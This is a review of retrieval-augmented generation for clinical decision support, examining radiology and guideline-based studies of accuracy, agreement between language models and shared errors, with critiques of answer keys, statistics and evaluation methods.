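# Retrieval-augmented generation in clinical decision support: accuracy, agreement between models, and shared errors

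## Retrieval, curated sources and what it means for models to agree

Retrieval-augmented generation has a language model answer questions using documents. Software finds passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. Developers of medical AI use the technique so that answers rest on clinical guidelines and reference works as well as on what the model learned in training. One question is whether the model then gets more answers right. Another is what agreement between models shows. If several models read the same passage and give the same answer, they may all be right, or the passage may have led them all to the same error.

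### Decision support and language models

Clinical decision support is an older and broader idea than retrieval-augmented generation. ONC's *Clinical Decision Support*, a reference page from the US government office for health information technology, defines it as a digital tool that provides timely information about a specific person to improve care. ONC's examples include order sets (ready-made bundles of tests and treatments), guidelines, diagnostic aids and computer alerts. All of them need medical knowledge in a form computers can use, data on the individual patient, and a system that combines the two.

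Much of this software follows fixed rules. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the example of a program that flags low potassium when a doctor orders digoxin, a heart drug. Such a rule works only if the potassium level is in a field that the program can read.

A large language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and answers questions in words, can process a radiology report or a doctor's typed question without reformatting. Sha, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for medical large language models*, attribute this to the models' architecture, which lets them connect clinical details that are several sentences apart or appear under different names. They also note that the models learn by predicting the next word, which does not guarantee that a fluent answer is true. The models' knowledge is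 also limited to their training data. Yang, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented generation for generative artificial intelligence in health care*, cite models that still estimated kidney function with outdated, race-based equations.

### From question to answer

In zero-shot answering, the baseline in most of the research, the model receives only the question and any answer options, with no retrieved text or worked examples. Retrieval adds a search before the model answers.

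Before anyone asks a question, developers collect documents and cut them into short passages. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* used 14 textbooks and 109 guidelines and consensus documents, cut into overlapping passages of at most 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). A separate program then converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar vectors.

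The same program also converts each incoming question into a vector. The search compares this vector with each stored one, typically by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products, and ranks the passages by the result. Many systems also score passages higher if they share words with the question, and some use another model to reorder the best candidates. In the system behind *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, the search keeps the 20 passages with the highest combined score. The software joins them to the question in a single prompt, from which the model generates its answer.

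The term retrieval-augmented generation comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020). In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, they trained a text generator together with a search over 21 million passages of Wikipedia and showed that swapping the index updated the system's knowledge. Medical systems now often leave the model unchanged and add text to its prompt. More elaborate ones, such as the radiology pipeline that Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025) describe in *Agentic large language models improve retrieval-based radiology question answering*, search repeatedly and give the model a written summary called an evidence report. In both cases the evidence is ordinary text, so a hospital can give the same passage to any model, but a single flawed passage can also reach every model at once.

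### What curation adds and what it leaves open

A curated source is one that experts have selected or reviewed, such as a clinical guideline or Radiopaedia, a peer-reviewed online reference for radiology. Expert selection keeps out much of what a general web search would return. Citations let a clinician read the passage behind a recommendation. When practice changes, editors can revise an entry, and the model can use the revision in its next answer without being retrained.

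The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules on software that drafts a diagnostic recommendation from a radiologist's written findings and clinical guidelines, as long as a clinician reviews and finalises the draft. It still oversees software that analyses the image itself, or that relies on information nobody can trace to "well-understood and accepted sources", such as peer-reviewed literature, guidelines and textbooks.

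Even a good curated source can lack useful material on a given question. Yang and colleagues note that little high-quality evidence exists on some patient groups, and that for them a system falls back on what the model learned in training. Wind and colleagues had a radiologist check the text that their pipeline retrieved from Radiopaedia for 104 questions. The text for only 48 met a strict standard that allowed no incorrect or off-topic content. A working doctor would not need so strict a standard, since a report with one stray paragraph may still help. But even on the 48 questions whose text passed, 25 models averaged only 81% correct.

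An expert-approved passage describes a disease in general, but the patient may have a second illness, an earlier operation or an unusual form of the disease. *Overview of RAG-based and LLM-based approaches to personalization in healthcare AI applications* criticizes most health applications of language models for giving answers that do not adequately reflect the individual's history and risks. Retrieval can address this only if the system also searches the patient's own records.

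Finally, a model can misuse the passages it retrieves. It can drop a qualification, merge two conflicting guidelines or cite a passage that does not support its claim. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, reviewed 157 evaluations of medical retrieval systems. Only 47 measured the quality of the search separately, and only 41 checked whether the answers stayed faithful to the retrieved text. Most of this literature therefore reports whether the final answer was right, but not which step failed when it was wrong.

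### One question, three models

An invented case shows how accuracy and agreement between models can differ. A 32-year-old woman on the contraceptive pill has a 5 cm liver lesion and no other liver disease. On MRI, the lesion brightens quickly and evenly after contrast is injected, except for a central scar, which is bright on T2-weighted images (on which fluid looks bright). The options are hepatic adenoma, focal nodular hyperplasia, haemangioma and fibrolamellar carcinoma. The best answer is focal nodular hyperplasia, a benign growth that doctors usually leave untreated.

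Without retrieval, Model A chooses hepatic adenoma, presumably because that tumour has a well-known link with the pill. With retrieval, it receives a passage stating that focal nodular hyperplasia enhances early and evenly and has a scar that is bright on T2, whereas the scar of a fibrolamellar carcinoma is usually dark. Model A then switches to the right answer.

Suppose two more models are given the same case. Without retrieval, Model B gives the right answer, and Model C chooses fibrolamellar carcinoma, a rare cancer of young adults that also tends to have a central scar. The helpful passage corrects Model C as well. If the search had instead returned a passage describing fibrolamellar carcinoma as a large liver mass with a central scar in a young adult without cirrhosis, all three models would have chosen that diagnosis. The description is accurate but omits the colour of the scar, which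 decides this case.

| Evidence | Model A | Model B | Model C | Majority share | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Adenoma | Focal nodular hyperplasia | Fibrolamellar carcinoma | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Helpful passage | Focal nodular hyperplasia | Focal nodular hyperplasia | Focal nodular hyperplasia | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Incomplete passage | Fibrolamellar carcinoma | Fibrolamellar carcinoma | Fibrolamellar carcinoma | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

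The majority share is the fraction of models that choose the most popular answer, right or wrong, and the share correct is the fraction that choose the right one. When Models A and C read the helpful passage, they become more accurate, so the panel also agrees more. With the incomplete passage, the panel agrees just as much, but on a wrong answer, and Model B no longer gives the correct answer it gave without a passage. Someone who recorded only whether the models agreed could not tell the last two rows of the table apart, though in the last one the woman may face a biopsy or an operation she does not need.

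### Why agreement rises when accuracy does

The majority share can never be lower than the share correct, because at least as many models give the most common answer as give the correct one. If retrieval raises the share correct to 90%, the majority share must be at least 90%, whatever the models have in common.

The same holds for two models over many questions. If each answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, at least one is wrong on no more than 40, so they agree on the right answer for at least 60. If each answers 90 correctly, that minimum rises to 80. These minimums hold however the models' errors are related. Agreement is expected to rise after retrieval if both models become more accurate, so a rise is not by itself evidence of harm.

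Evidence that retrieval does harm has to come from the models' errors. Suppose that without retrieval two models are each wrong on 20 questions, and both are wrong on 8 of them. The second model is then right on 12 of the 20 questions the first gets wrong. Suppose that with retrieval each is wrong on only 10 questions, but both are still wrong on 8. Each model has halved its errors, so a patient who gets an answer from either one is better off. But the second model is now right on only 2 of the 10 questions the first gets wrong, which makes it a much weaker check. Accuracy and agreement would both rise, and neither figure would reveal this loss.

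Homogenisation is the general term for different models moving towards the same answers, whether or not those answers are right. In the study of algorithms, Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, used "outcome homogenization" for the extent to which the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker, and proposed that shared components make outcomes more alike. Tests on fairness benchmarks supported this for shared training data but gave mixed results for shared underlying models. A retrieved passage is also a shared component, but these tests did not cover retrieval.

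Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a group's decisions can get worse when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate for each user alone. Their motivating cases are job applications and loans, where decision-makers pick from a common pool. Doctors do not compete for diagnoses, so the theorem does not transfer directly. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against condemning sameness too quickly and reject the analogy with a single crop that one pest can wipe out. Their caution seems right in medicine, where guidelines exist largely to make doctors' decisions more alike, and where it is not a failure for ten hospitals to treat the same infection with the same effective drug.

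### Switching models and asking for a second opinion

Whether a hospital should welcome agreement between models depends on its purpose, and one purpose is continuity when the model behind a tool changes. Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, observe that this happens often, because organisations change suppliers, install new versions and route questions to different models to save time or money. Sometimes the hospital has little say, because AI companies update their models often and eventually withdraw old versions, as *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* reports. An update can also change the answer to an identical question, so *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* recommends a new assessment after each substantial update.

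Newer models are not reliably better. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing*, later releases scored higher on average, but models from the same period differed so much that the researchers advise hospitals to consider freezing versions and to re-test before upgrading. If the old and new models both reach the right answer because they are given the same sound passage, changing models matters less, and homogenisation is a benefit.

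The other use is checking, for which models that rely on the same text are less useful. *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) treats agreement between GPT-4 and Claude 3 as a strong sign that a diagnosis is right, and compares it to having several radiologists review a hard case. When the two models agreed, they were right 91.3% of the time on one dataset and 77.6% on the other, so more than one in five agreed diagnoses on the second dataset were wrong. Larger panels can also agree on wrong answers. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight answers to each question from three medical question sets. All eight matched on more than half of the questions, and between 13.4% and 22.3% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

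Neither result involves a shared passage, so models can agree on wrong answers without retrieval. The effect of shared text on the value of a vote is easier to see when models read one another's work. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) let AI agents consult on medical questions. The agents became unanimous more often, but their unanimous answers became less accurate. As a way of spotting errors, agreement after consultation scored 54 to 57 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The loss persisted when the agents ran on three different models. Nguyen and colleagues advise using the votes agents cast before they interact to decide which cases go to a human.

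## Radiology questions answered with and without retrieved evidence

Radiology suits tests of retrieval because a short text with the patient's history and a description of the scan can convey much of a case. Two related studies used the same 104 questions, with Radiopaedia as their only source. One searched it once per question, and the other searched it repeatedly. Several researchers worked on both studies, so most of this evidence comes from one connected group of researchers in Aachen, Erlangen and Munich.

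### One search per question

For *RadioRAG*, Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2024) adapted 80 questions from the Case Collection of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), an online archive of peer-reviewed cases. Each question gave the patient's history and the image caption, without the image or a list of candidate diagnoses, and asked for the most likely diagnosis. Because these cases were already online and a model could have been trained on them, a radiologist wrote 24 new questions, and a second radiologist checked them. Some of the new questions also ask for a diagnosis, while others ask for a fact, such as which contrast agent can reveal a leak in a repaired bile duct.

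The retrieval method published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2025 uses OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to reduce each question to at most five key phrases. Software looks up five Radiopaedia articles for each phrase, cuts them into passages of 1,000 tokens and keeps the three passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. The tested model receives these passages with instructions to use them, answer in one sentence and say "I don't know" if it does not know. GPT-4 took about 115 seconds per question with retrieval and 30 without.

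Six models answered the questions with and without retrieval in April 2024. On the 80 RSNA questions, retrieval clearly helped two of them. GPT-3.5-turbo went from 53 right answers to 59, and the open model Mixtral-8x7B went from 52 to 61. The other four gained at most two. GPT-4 rose from 62 to 63, and the much smaller Mistral-7B stayed at 44. On the 24 new questions, all six improved. GPT-4 gained the least, with one more right answer, and Mistral-7B gained the most, going from 11 to 17.

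Across the six models' combined answers, accuracy rose with retrieval from 65% to 69% on the RSNA cases and from 58% to 73% on the new questions. A smaller gain on the RSNA cases would be expected if some of them were in the models' training data, because retrieval would then add less. But more of the new questions are about plain facts, which are easy to find in an encyclopaedia, and 24 questions are too few to separate the two explanations.

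Real models were tested on one of the RSNA cases that resembles the invented liver case above. A six-year-old boy has a large liver mass, and the biopsy shows abnormal spindle-shaped cells. Without retrieval, GPT-4 and Llama3-70B correctly diagnosed undifferentiated embryonal sarcoma. Three models chose hepatoblastoma, a more common childhood liver cancer, and Mistral-7B chose a nerve tumour. The search found Radiopaedia's article on the sarcoma, and with it all six models gave the right diagnosis.

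The search could also fail badly. For a 15-year-old with scoliosis, frequent nosebleeds and a small nodule in one lung, it returned a passage on the causes of scoliosis. Without that passage, GPT-4 and Llama3-70B both suggested hereditary haemorrhagic telangiectasia, an inherited blood vessel disorder that causes nosebleeds and can produce such nodules. After reading it, Llama3-70B switched to neurofibromatosis, a different genetic disease, and GPT-4 answered that the text did not contain enough information.

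Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues judged the retrieved articles relevant for 78 of the 104 questions. On the RSNA cases, GPT-4 correctly answered 53 of the 58 questions with relevant articles but only 10 of the 22 without them. The lack of relevant articles may not explain the whole gap, because diseases that Radiopaedia covers poorly are probably rare and hard for models anyway.

### Searching for every answer option

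RaR (radiology Retrieval and Reasoning), the multi-step pipeline introduced earlier, replaces the single search with several steps of retrieval and reasoning for each question. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025, *npj Digital Medicine* version) illustrates it with a question about a mass in the left atrium of the heart. The possible answers are cardiac myxoma, papillary fibroelastoma, rhabdomyosarcoma and a blood clot.

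Mistral Large first shortens the question to a list of clinical keywords, so that phrases like "what is the most likely diagnosis" do not affect the search. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then plans a report with one section per answer option and creates a separate research task for each option, which makes four tasks for the atrial question.

Each task searches Radiopaedia for its option alone, then for the option with findings from the case. If the results are poor, it simplifies the terms or tries synonyms. If four attempts don't find enough evidence, it records that. Otherwise GPT-4o-mini writes up the evidence for and against the option, with links to the articles. It then joins the sections and adds an introduction and a conclusion, which should compare the options without recommending one. The tested model reads this report with the question and picks an answer.

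The pipeline writes one report per question, and every tested model reads that same report. GPT-4o-mini answers none of the test questions, but it selects which of Radiopaedia's findings the other models receive and how they are worded. If it left out the colour of the scar in the invented liver case, the other models could supply that detail only from their own training. Wind and colleagues use a common report to keep the comparison fair, so no model can score higher because it happened to receive better evidence. The common report is a weakness when one model is used to check another, since an error by one small model can reach all of them. Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering*, reused the pipeline with 34 models to study how they behave as a group.

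RaR uses another model to choose keywords, searches more often than the single search, and supplies a written summary instead of raw passages. It also searches for each answer option by name. One of the options in a multiple-choice test is correct, so RaR always looks up the right diagnosis, whereas the single search has to find it from the symptoms. Wind and colleagues intend the system for open questions but tested it only with the options supplied, so some of its advantage over the single search may come from the options. A doctor with a puzzling scan has no such list unless she writes one, but radiologists often have a few candidate diagnoses in mind, and the test is closer to practice in those cases.

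### Results for 25 models

Wind and colleagues made the 104 questions multiple-choice, with four options each. GPT-4o and o3, another OpenAI model, drafted the wrong options, and a radiologist reviewed them all. The researchers then tested 25 models, ranging from half a billion to 671 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and their count is a rough measure of a model's size. Each model answered every question without retrieval, with the single search and with RaR. A second test used 65 questions that two radiologists had written in the style of the German board examination, with five options each. None of these questions was available online.

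On the 104 questions, average accuracy was 67% without retrieval, 69% with the single search and 75% with RaR. On the 65 board questions, RaR raised average accuracy from 81% to 88%. This gain matters more than its size suggests, because the models were least likely to have seen the board questions before.

The 25 models together gave 2,600 answers to the 104 questions in each condition, of which 1,746 were right without retrieval and 1,942 were right with RaR, a net gain of 196. Wind and colleagues report that 375 answers were wrong without retrieval and right with it, which implies that 179 went from right to wrong, roughly one for every two corrected.

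Misleading evidence may not explain all these losses, since any change to a prompt can change the answers of a model that is close to guessing. Qwen 2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, changed 22 answers from wrong to right and 17 from right to wrong, which looks more like reshuffled guesses than learning. GPT-5 corrected seven answers and changed none from right to wrong. The losses still matter to a hospital, because they correspond to patients for whom the model alone would have been right.

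### Why smaller models gained more

Wind and colleagues divide 24 of the models into four groups and leave out one that fits none of them. Small models have up to 8 billion parameters, mid-sized ones have roughly 17 to 123 billion, and the largest have, or probably have, more than 200 billion. The fourth group holds models with extra training on medical text. The figures below are based on each group's total correct answers to the 104 questions.

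| Group | Models | Without retrieval | Single search | RaR | Errors removed by RaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7 | 52% | 57% | 64% | 24% |
| Mid-sized | 7 | 71% | 72% | 78% | 25% |
| Largest | 6 | 80% | 80% | 83% | 16% |
| Medically trained | 4 | 67% | 67% | 75% | 26% |

The usual explanation for why small models gain more from retrieval is that they know less. That fits the single search, which produced a significant gain only among the small models. With RaR, small models gained more percentage points than mid-sized ones because they started with more errors, but errors fell by about a quarter in both groups (last column).

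Mid-sized models gained little from the single search but much more from RaR. Wind and colleagues argue that these models can follow a structured argument but often cannot find and combine the evidence for it, which RaR does for them in advance. A very small model apparently cannot make much use of a long report, even a good one. When the report was relevant, Qwen 2.5-0.5B still chose a wrong answer on 27 of 48 questions, compared with 2 for o3.

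The largest models answered 76% to 86% of the questions correctly without retrieved evidence, so they had the least room to improve. Their average gain of three points was not statistically significant, but with only six models in the group, this is weak evidence that retrieval doesn't help them. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 79 right answers to 89 and GPT-5 from 85 to 92, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 85 to 83. On the board questions, the group's average did not change. The argument for using retrieval with such models therefore depends more on the links to sources in the report than on accuracy.

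The four medically trained models gained about as much from RaR as general models of similar size, so medical training did not replace retrieval. One of the four, Llama3-Med42-70B, scored below the general model Llama3.3-70B both without retrieval (72% against 76%) and with RaR (79% against 83%).

RaR is slow. Average time per question rose from 54 to 324 seconds on the 104 questions and from 35 to 168 seconds on the board set. Preparing the report accounts for about 100 seconds of the increase on the larger set, and most of the rest is the time a model needs to read a long text and answer. The increase varied widely between models. Qwen 3-235B took 1,703 seconds, more than 28 minutes, instead of 97, and got one more question right. Five minutes may be acceptable for a routine scan that someone will report in the afternoon, but Wind and colleagues doubt that the method suits emergencies.

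### How much of the gain came from good evidence

On the 48 of 104 questions whose reports met the strict standard described earlier, average accuracy rose from 68% to 81%.

On average, the models answered about 70 of the 104 questions correctly without retrieval (67%) and 78 with it (75%). The 48 questions with relevant reports account for about 33 of the right answers without retrieval and 39 of those with it. That leaves about 37 and 39 right answers on the other 56 questions, or 66% and 70%. The counts for individual models in Wind and colleagues' supplement give the same result. By those counts, 141 of the 196 extra right answers with retrieval came from the 48 questions with relevant reports.

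Without retrieval, the models did about equally well on both groups of questions (68% and 66%), so the difference in gain does not come from one group being much easier. Most of RaR's benefit seems to depend on the search finding the right material. The small gain on the other 56 questions may come from reports that failed the standard but still contained the fact needed to answer the question.

For the board questions, the team's radiologist judged 48 of the 65 reports relevant, perhaps because examination questions use more standard wording, which makes a matching article easier to find. With RaR, the models correctly answered about 88% of the questions with relevant reports and about 89% of those without. Relevance presumably mattered less here because most models could answer the questions without relevant reports unaided.

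Wind and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a wrong answer given despite a relevant report, which is narrower than the usual meaning of invented content. They report an average rate of 9.2% on both question sets and take this as a sign of consistency. But they divide by all the questions, including those whose reports failed the relevance standard and so could not count as hallucinations. Among questions with relevant reports, the models answered about 20% wrong on the 104 questions, the harder set, and 12.5% wrong on the board set.

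The study's definition of hallucination requires a report, so there is no hallucination rate for models without retrieval. The study therefore bases its claim that RaR reduces hallucinations on the rise in accuracy, and did not compare how often models invented content with and without retrieval.

### Errors that good evidence did not prevent

Wind and colleagues also examined individual cases and describe three ways in which models misused or ignored the report. One of these is a "context integration" error, in which the model noticed the right findings but did not combine them. In one case, a two-year-old has a large mass in the lung. Most models chose a muscle-type tumour because the biopsy pointed that way, and overlooked the child's age and the appearance of the scan, which together indicate pleuropulmonary blastoma, a rare lung cancer of early childhood. The team's radiologist combined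 the details and answered correctly.

What the researchers call "context independence" usually leads to a right answer. In one case, a patient had very dense material in the arteries of the lung after a procedure that injects cement into a broken vertebra. All the models recognised that cement had travelled there, although the radiologist had rejected the report as irrelevant. On average, 37% of all answers were right despite a report that failed the standard. Such answers raise the score, but a doctor who follows the links to see why the model is confident may find that the cited articles do not support the answer.

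The error that matters most for agreement between models is the "reasoning shortcut", in which a model relies on a familiar association and ignores a detail in the report that rules it out. Wind and colleagues give the example of the 15-year-old with scoliosis and nosebleeds. All 25 models chose a pulmonary arteriovenous malformation, an abnormal direct connection between an artery and a vein in the lung. The answer key gives pulmonary varix, a widened vein without such a connection. Wind and colleagues write that the report described this difference, but the models relied on the association between nosebleeds and malformations.

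There is reason to doubt the answer key, according to which all 25 models made the same error despite being given the correction. The appendix in which Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues list their sources gives the title of the original RSNA case as "Pulmonary arteriovenous malformation". The question mentions a nodule but does not describe its blood vessels, so nothing in it rules out the malformation. Frequent nosebleeds also point to the inherited disorder that GPT-4 had suggested in the earlier study, and such malformations are typical of that disorder. All 25 models may well have been right, in which case the test recorded a correct answer as a shared error.

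The same doubt about the answer key applies to the human comparison. The radiologist also chose the malformation at first and changed to varix after reading the report. Wind and colleagues present the change as a correction, but if the key is wrong, the report led the radiologist to abandon the right diagnosis. One wrong answer in the key among 104 questions would barely change the averages. It matters a great deal for any study that looks for questions all the models get wrong, because an error in the key produces that pattern.

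### The same reports in a radiologist's hands

A model's score could rise because the reports contain useful medicine or only because language models can easily use their text. To find out which, Wind and colleagues gave the 104 questions to a radiologist with seven years of experience, first without aid and then with the reports the models had received. The radiologist answered 53 correctly (51%) without help and 71 (68%) with the reports, a gain of 17 points, about twice the average model's. Without retrieval, 17 of the 25 models scored significantly higher than the unaided radiologist. When the models and the radiologist all had the reports, only GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3 scored significantly higher than the radiologist.

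The result suggests that the reports contain real diagnostic information. But it comes from one radiologist who answered the same questions twice, always with the reports in the second round, so some of the gain could come from familiarity with the questions. On the board set, the same radiologist improved from 74% to 85%, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.065). This radiologist also rated the relevance of the reports and reviewed the models' answers for correctness, which seems inconsistent with the study's statement that the radiologist never had access to the answer key or the models' responses.

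The low starting score is weak evidence about radiologists in general, because they train to read images and here had only a written description. In the earlier study, a different radiologist with nine years of experience answered the same 104 questions in free text, without answer options, and got 65 right. The two radiologists' scores differed by 12 questions, which is more than RaR's average gain of about eight.

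### Limits of the questions

All these tests replace the scan with a description by someone who already knew what mattered in it. If a caption mentions a central scar, for example, the model doesn't have to find the scar itself, and models tend to do worse when they must. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* cites two radiology studies in which GPT-4-type systems scored lower with images than with text. The results above therefore apply to a doctor who has read the scan and types in the findings, and they are weak evidence of how well software performs when it reads the scan itself.

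The prompt for drafting the wrong multiple-choice options asked for difficult ones, including "synonyms" of the correct answer, although a true synonym would also be correct. A radiologist reviewed the options, but at least one question still looks ambiguous. In it, a 66-year-old woman has a round, fatty breast lump with a calcified rim, and the options include "oil cyst secondary to fat necrosis" and "BI-RADS 2 - Rim Calcifications". Both could describe this lump, because an oil cyst is a benign finding that often has a calcified rim, and BI-RADS 2 is the standard category for benign findings.

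The format also affects the comparison between the two search methods. The single-search prompt allowed models to say they did not know, which scores as wrong. Without retrieval, the prompt was to choose an option, and a blind guess among four is right a quarter of the time. This difference in prompts may have lowered the single search's accuracy by a few points, although the results do not show how often models declined to answer.

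Training overlap is a concern beyond the 80 RSNA cases. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues published their 24 new questions with the answers. Wind's team tested its models in July and August 2025, and several of them, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, were trained on text collected after the *RadioRAG* preprint first appeared in July 2024. Their training data could therefore have included the questions. Only the board set is unlikely to have been in any model's training data, and it is now public too.

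The question set is also small, at 104 questions, so one answer changes a model's accuracy by almost a percentage point. Mistral Large's 81% with RaR has a margin of error from 72% to 88%. Only two of the 25 models improved significantly with retrieval when tested individually: Ministral-8B, from 49 right answers to 69, and Qwen 2.5-7B, from 57 to 74.

The P value for the whole group (1.1 × 10⁻⁷) comes from comparing the 25 models' average scores with and without RaR. It is good evidence that another model would also gain on these 104 questions with these 104 reports, but much weaker evidence about new questions. The pipeline produced only one report per question and every model read it, so a report that happened to be good or bad affected all the models together.

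Retrieval also improved accuracy in other radiology studies, but *Enhancing pancreatic cancer staging with large language models* (2026) describes such studies as still scarce. In *Feasibility of retrieval-augmented generation for large language models with Japanese input*, GPT-4o's score on the Japanese board examination for radiologists rose from 74.9% to 82.1% when it was given a collection of 32 Japanese textbooks and guidelines on radiotherapy. This gain is about the same size as RaR's, although the source and language were different.

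*Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation* tested language models on 100 invented requests for advice on iodinated contrast, the dye that patients receive before many CT scans. Llama 3.2-11B, a model small enough to run inside a hospital, hallucinated in 8% of its replies without retrieval and in none with it. A radiologist blinded to the source of each reply still ranked those of GPT-4o mini, a commercial model used without retrieval, above Llama's, while the language models used as judges ranked Llama's higher.

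## Guideline questions, pooled trials and expert audits in the rest of medicine

Most of the radiology evidence comes from 169 questions and one reference site. Elsewhere in medicine, researchers have tested retrieval on guidelines for cancer, stroke and HIV, on examination questions and on questions from real patients. Its effect ranged from almost tripling the number of correct answers to lowering accuracy by five percentage points, so an average across these tests describes few of them well.

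### An odds ratio of 1.35

The meta-analysis *Improving large language model applications in biomedicine with retrieval-augmented generation* (Liu, McCoy and Wright, 2025) combined studies that compared language models with and without retrieval on clinical tasks. It found a pooled odds ratio of 1.35 in favour of retrieval (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). Later papers quote this figure as a general finding. For instance, *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) cites it alongside its own results on oral cancer.

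An odds ratio of 1.35 multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.35, which is not the same as 35% more right answers. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 1.35 gives odds of 2.025, or about 67 right answers in 100. The table gives the same calculation for other starting points and for both ends of the confidence interval.

| Correct without retrieval | Low end (1.19) | Pooled estimate (1.35) | High end (1.53) |
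|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 44% | 47% | 50% |
| 60% | 64% | 67% | 70% |
| 80% | 83% | 84% | 86% |
| 90% | 91% | 92% | 93% |

The same odds ratio adds about seven percentage points to an accuracy of 60% and little more than two to an accuracy of 90%, so a strong model would gain fewer points than a weak one even if retrieval worked equally well for both. On the 104 radiology questions, the odds ratio is about 1.44 for RaR and about 1.1 for the single search.

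The pooled studies, which include Zakka and colleagues' 2024 paper on the retrieval system Almanac, tested an earlier generation of models. Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare*, found that healthcare studies of that period mostly used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models answer more medical questions correctly without retrieval, so the pooled estimate of 1.35 is a poor guide to what a hospital would gain by adding retrieval to one of them.

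Patel, Khand and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models*, searched the literature up to May 2026. They did not pool the results of the 35 studies they found, because the studies differed too much in models, tasks and measures. Seventeen used retrieval, seven used fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), and 11 combined methods. In guideline-based tasks, retrieval raised accuracy from 71.1% to 92.1% in one comparison and from 78.9% to 94.7% in another. A test of 38 questions would produce these percentages, so the gains may be only eight and six answers. The benefit was inconsistent among larger reasoning models. Patel and colleagues judged 25 studies to be at high risk of bias and only one at low risk. Twenty-two of the 35 studies were computer benchmarks, and four were small prospective proof-of-concept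 trials.

Zhao and colleagues found that most evaluations also do not measure the search separately or check whether answers stay faithful to the retrieved text. *Retrieval-augmented generation in medicine* (2026) reports that most studies use public data and that their search software often works best in English. Two German studies are useful partly for that reason.

### The same model with and without the guideline

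Vollmer and colleagues compared each of five models' answers with and without passages from the 156-page German national guideline on cancer of the oral cavity, which keeps differences between models out of the comparison. Two surgeons, an oncologist and a medical informatician developed 50 questions on the guideline. Twenty-two ask for facts, 17 for the strength of a recommendation and six for a clinical decision, and five describe a patient. When answering with passages, the models received the five that a search ranked highest.

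Claude Sonnet 5, whose developer had no model in the test, compared each answer with the guideline's and scored its accuracy from one to five. It also flagged hallucinations, defined as invented details or claims that contradict the guideline or established knowledge.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with guideline | Answers with hallucinations, alone | Answers with hallucinations, with guideline |
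|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 36% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 58% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 28% | 4% |

The average gain was 0.64 points. The three models that started lowest clearly improved, while the smaller gains of DeepSeek and GPT-5 could be due to chance. With the guideline, the gap between the best and worst models fell from 0.78 points to 0.14, partly because the scale stops at five. Still, a hospital that used this guideline and changed its model would probably notice little difference in accuracy. Average scores cannot show whether the remaining errors were the same in all five models.

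Three surgeons also rated the answers. They were not supposed to know which ones came from a model with the guideline, so software first removed the citations. But when Vollmer and colleagues asked them to guess, they were right in 98.5% of 1,498 guesses, so their scores may partly reflect what they expected of retrieval. Their average score for Custom GPT, a version of GPT-5 with the guideline uploaded, rose from 3.80 to 4.78 between the first and second rounds of rating. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that the automated judge could share this bias, since the main evidence for its reliability is its agreement with the same surgeons. The same problem may have gone unnoticed in other studies that rely on blinded experts.

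The fall in the average hallucination rate, from 42% to 4%, also depends on the judge and the definition. In the first round, the surgeons flagged only 1% to 10% of the answers from the four open models without the guideline, and 7% of those from Custom GPT, which had it. The judge later found hallucinations in 26% to 64% of the answers from the same four models without the guideline. In the second round, the surgeons' overall rate was close to the judge's, so either the definition or the surgeons' strictness had changed. Vollmer and colleagues treat the later figures as replacing the earlier ones. I expect the direction of the effect to hold, because a model that has to state the strength of a recommendation without access to its text will often guess, but the size of the fall is less certain.

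Vollmer and colleagues concede that questions drawn from a guideline favour a model that can read it. The effect recurred on 25 further questions from the same guideline (a gain of 1.11 points) and on 20 questions from another German guideline, on jaw necrosis (1.07 points). In *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, Gemini 2.5 scored 52% without retrieval and 66% with it, but the researchers caution that they knew the questions and could choose texts that suited those questions.

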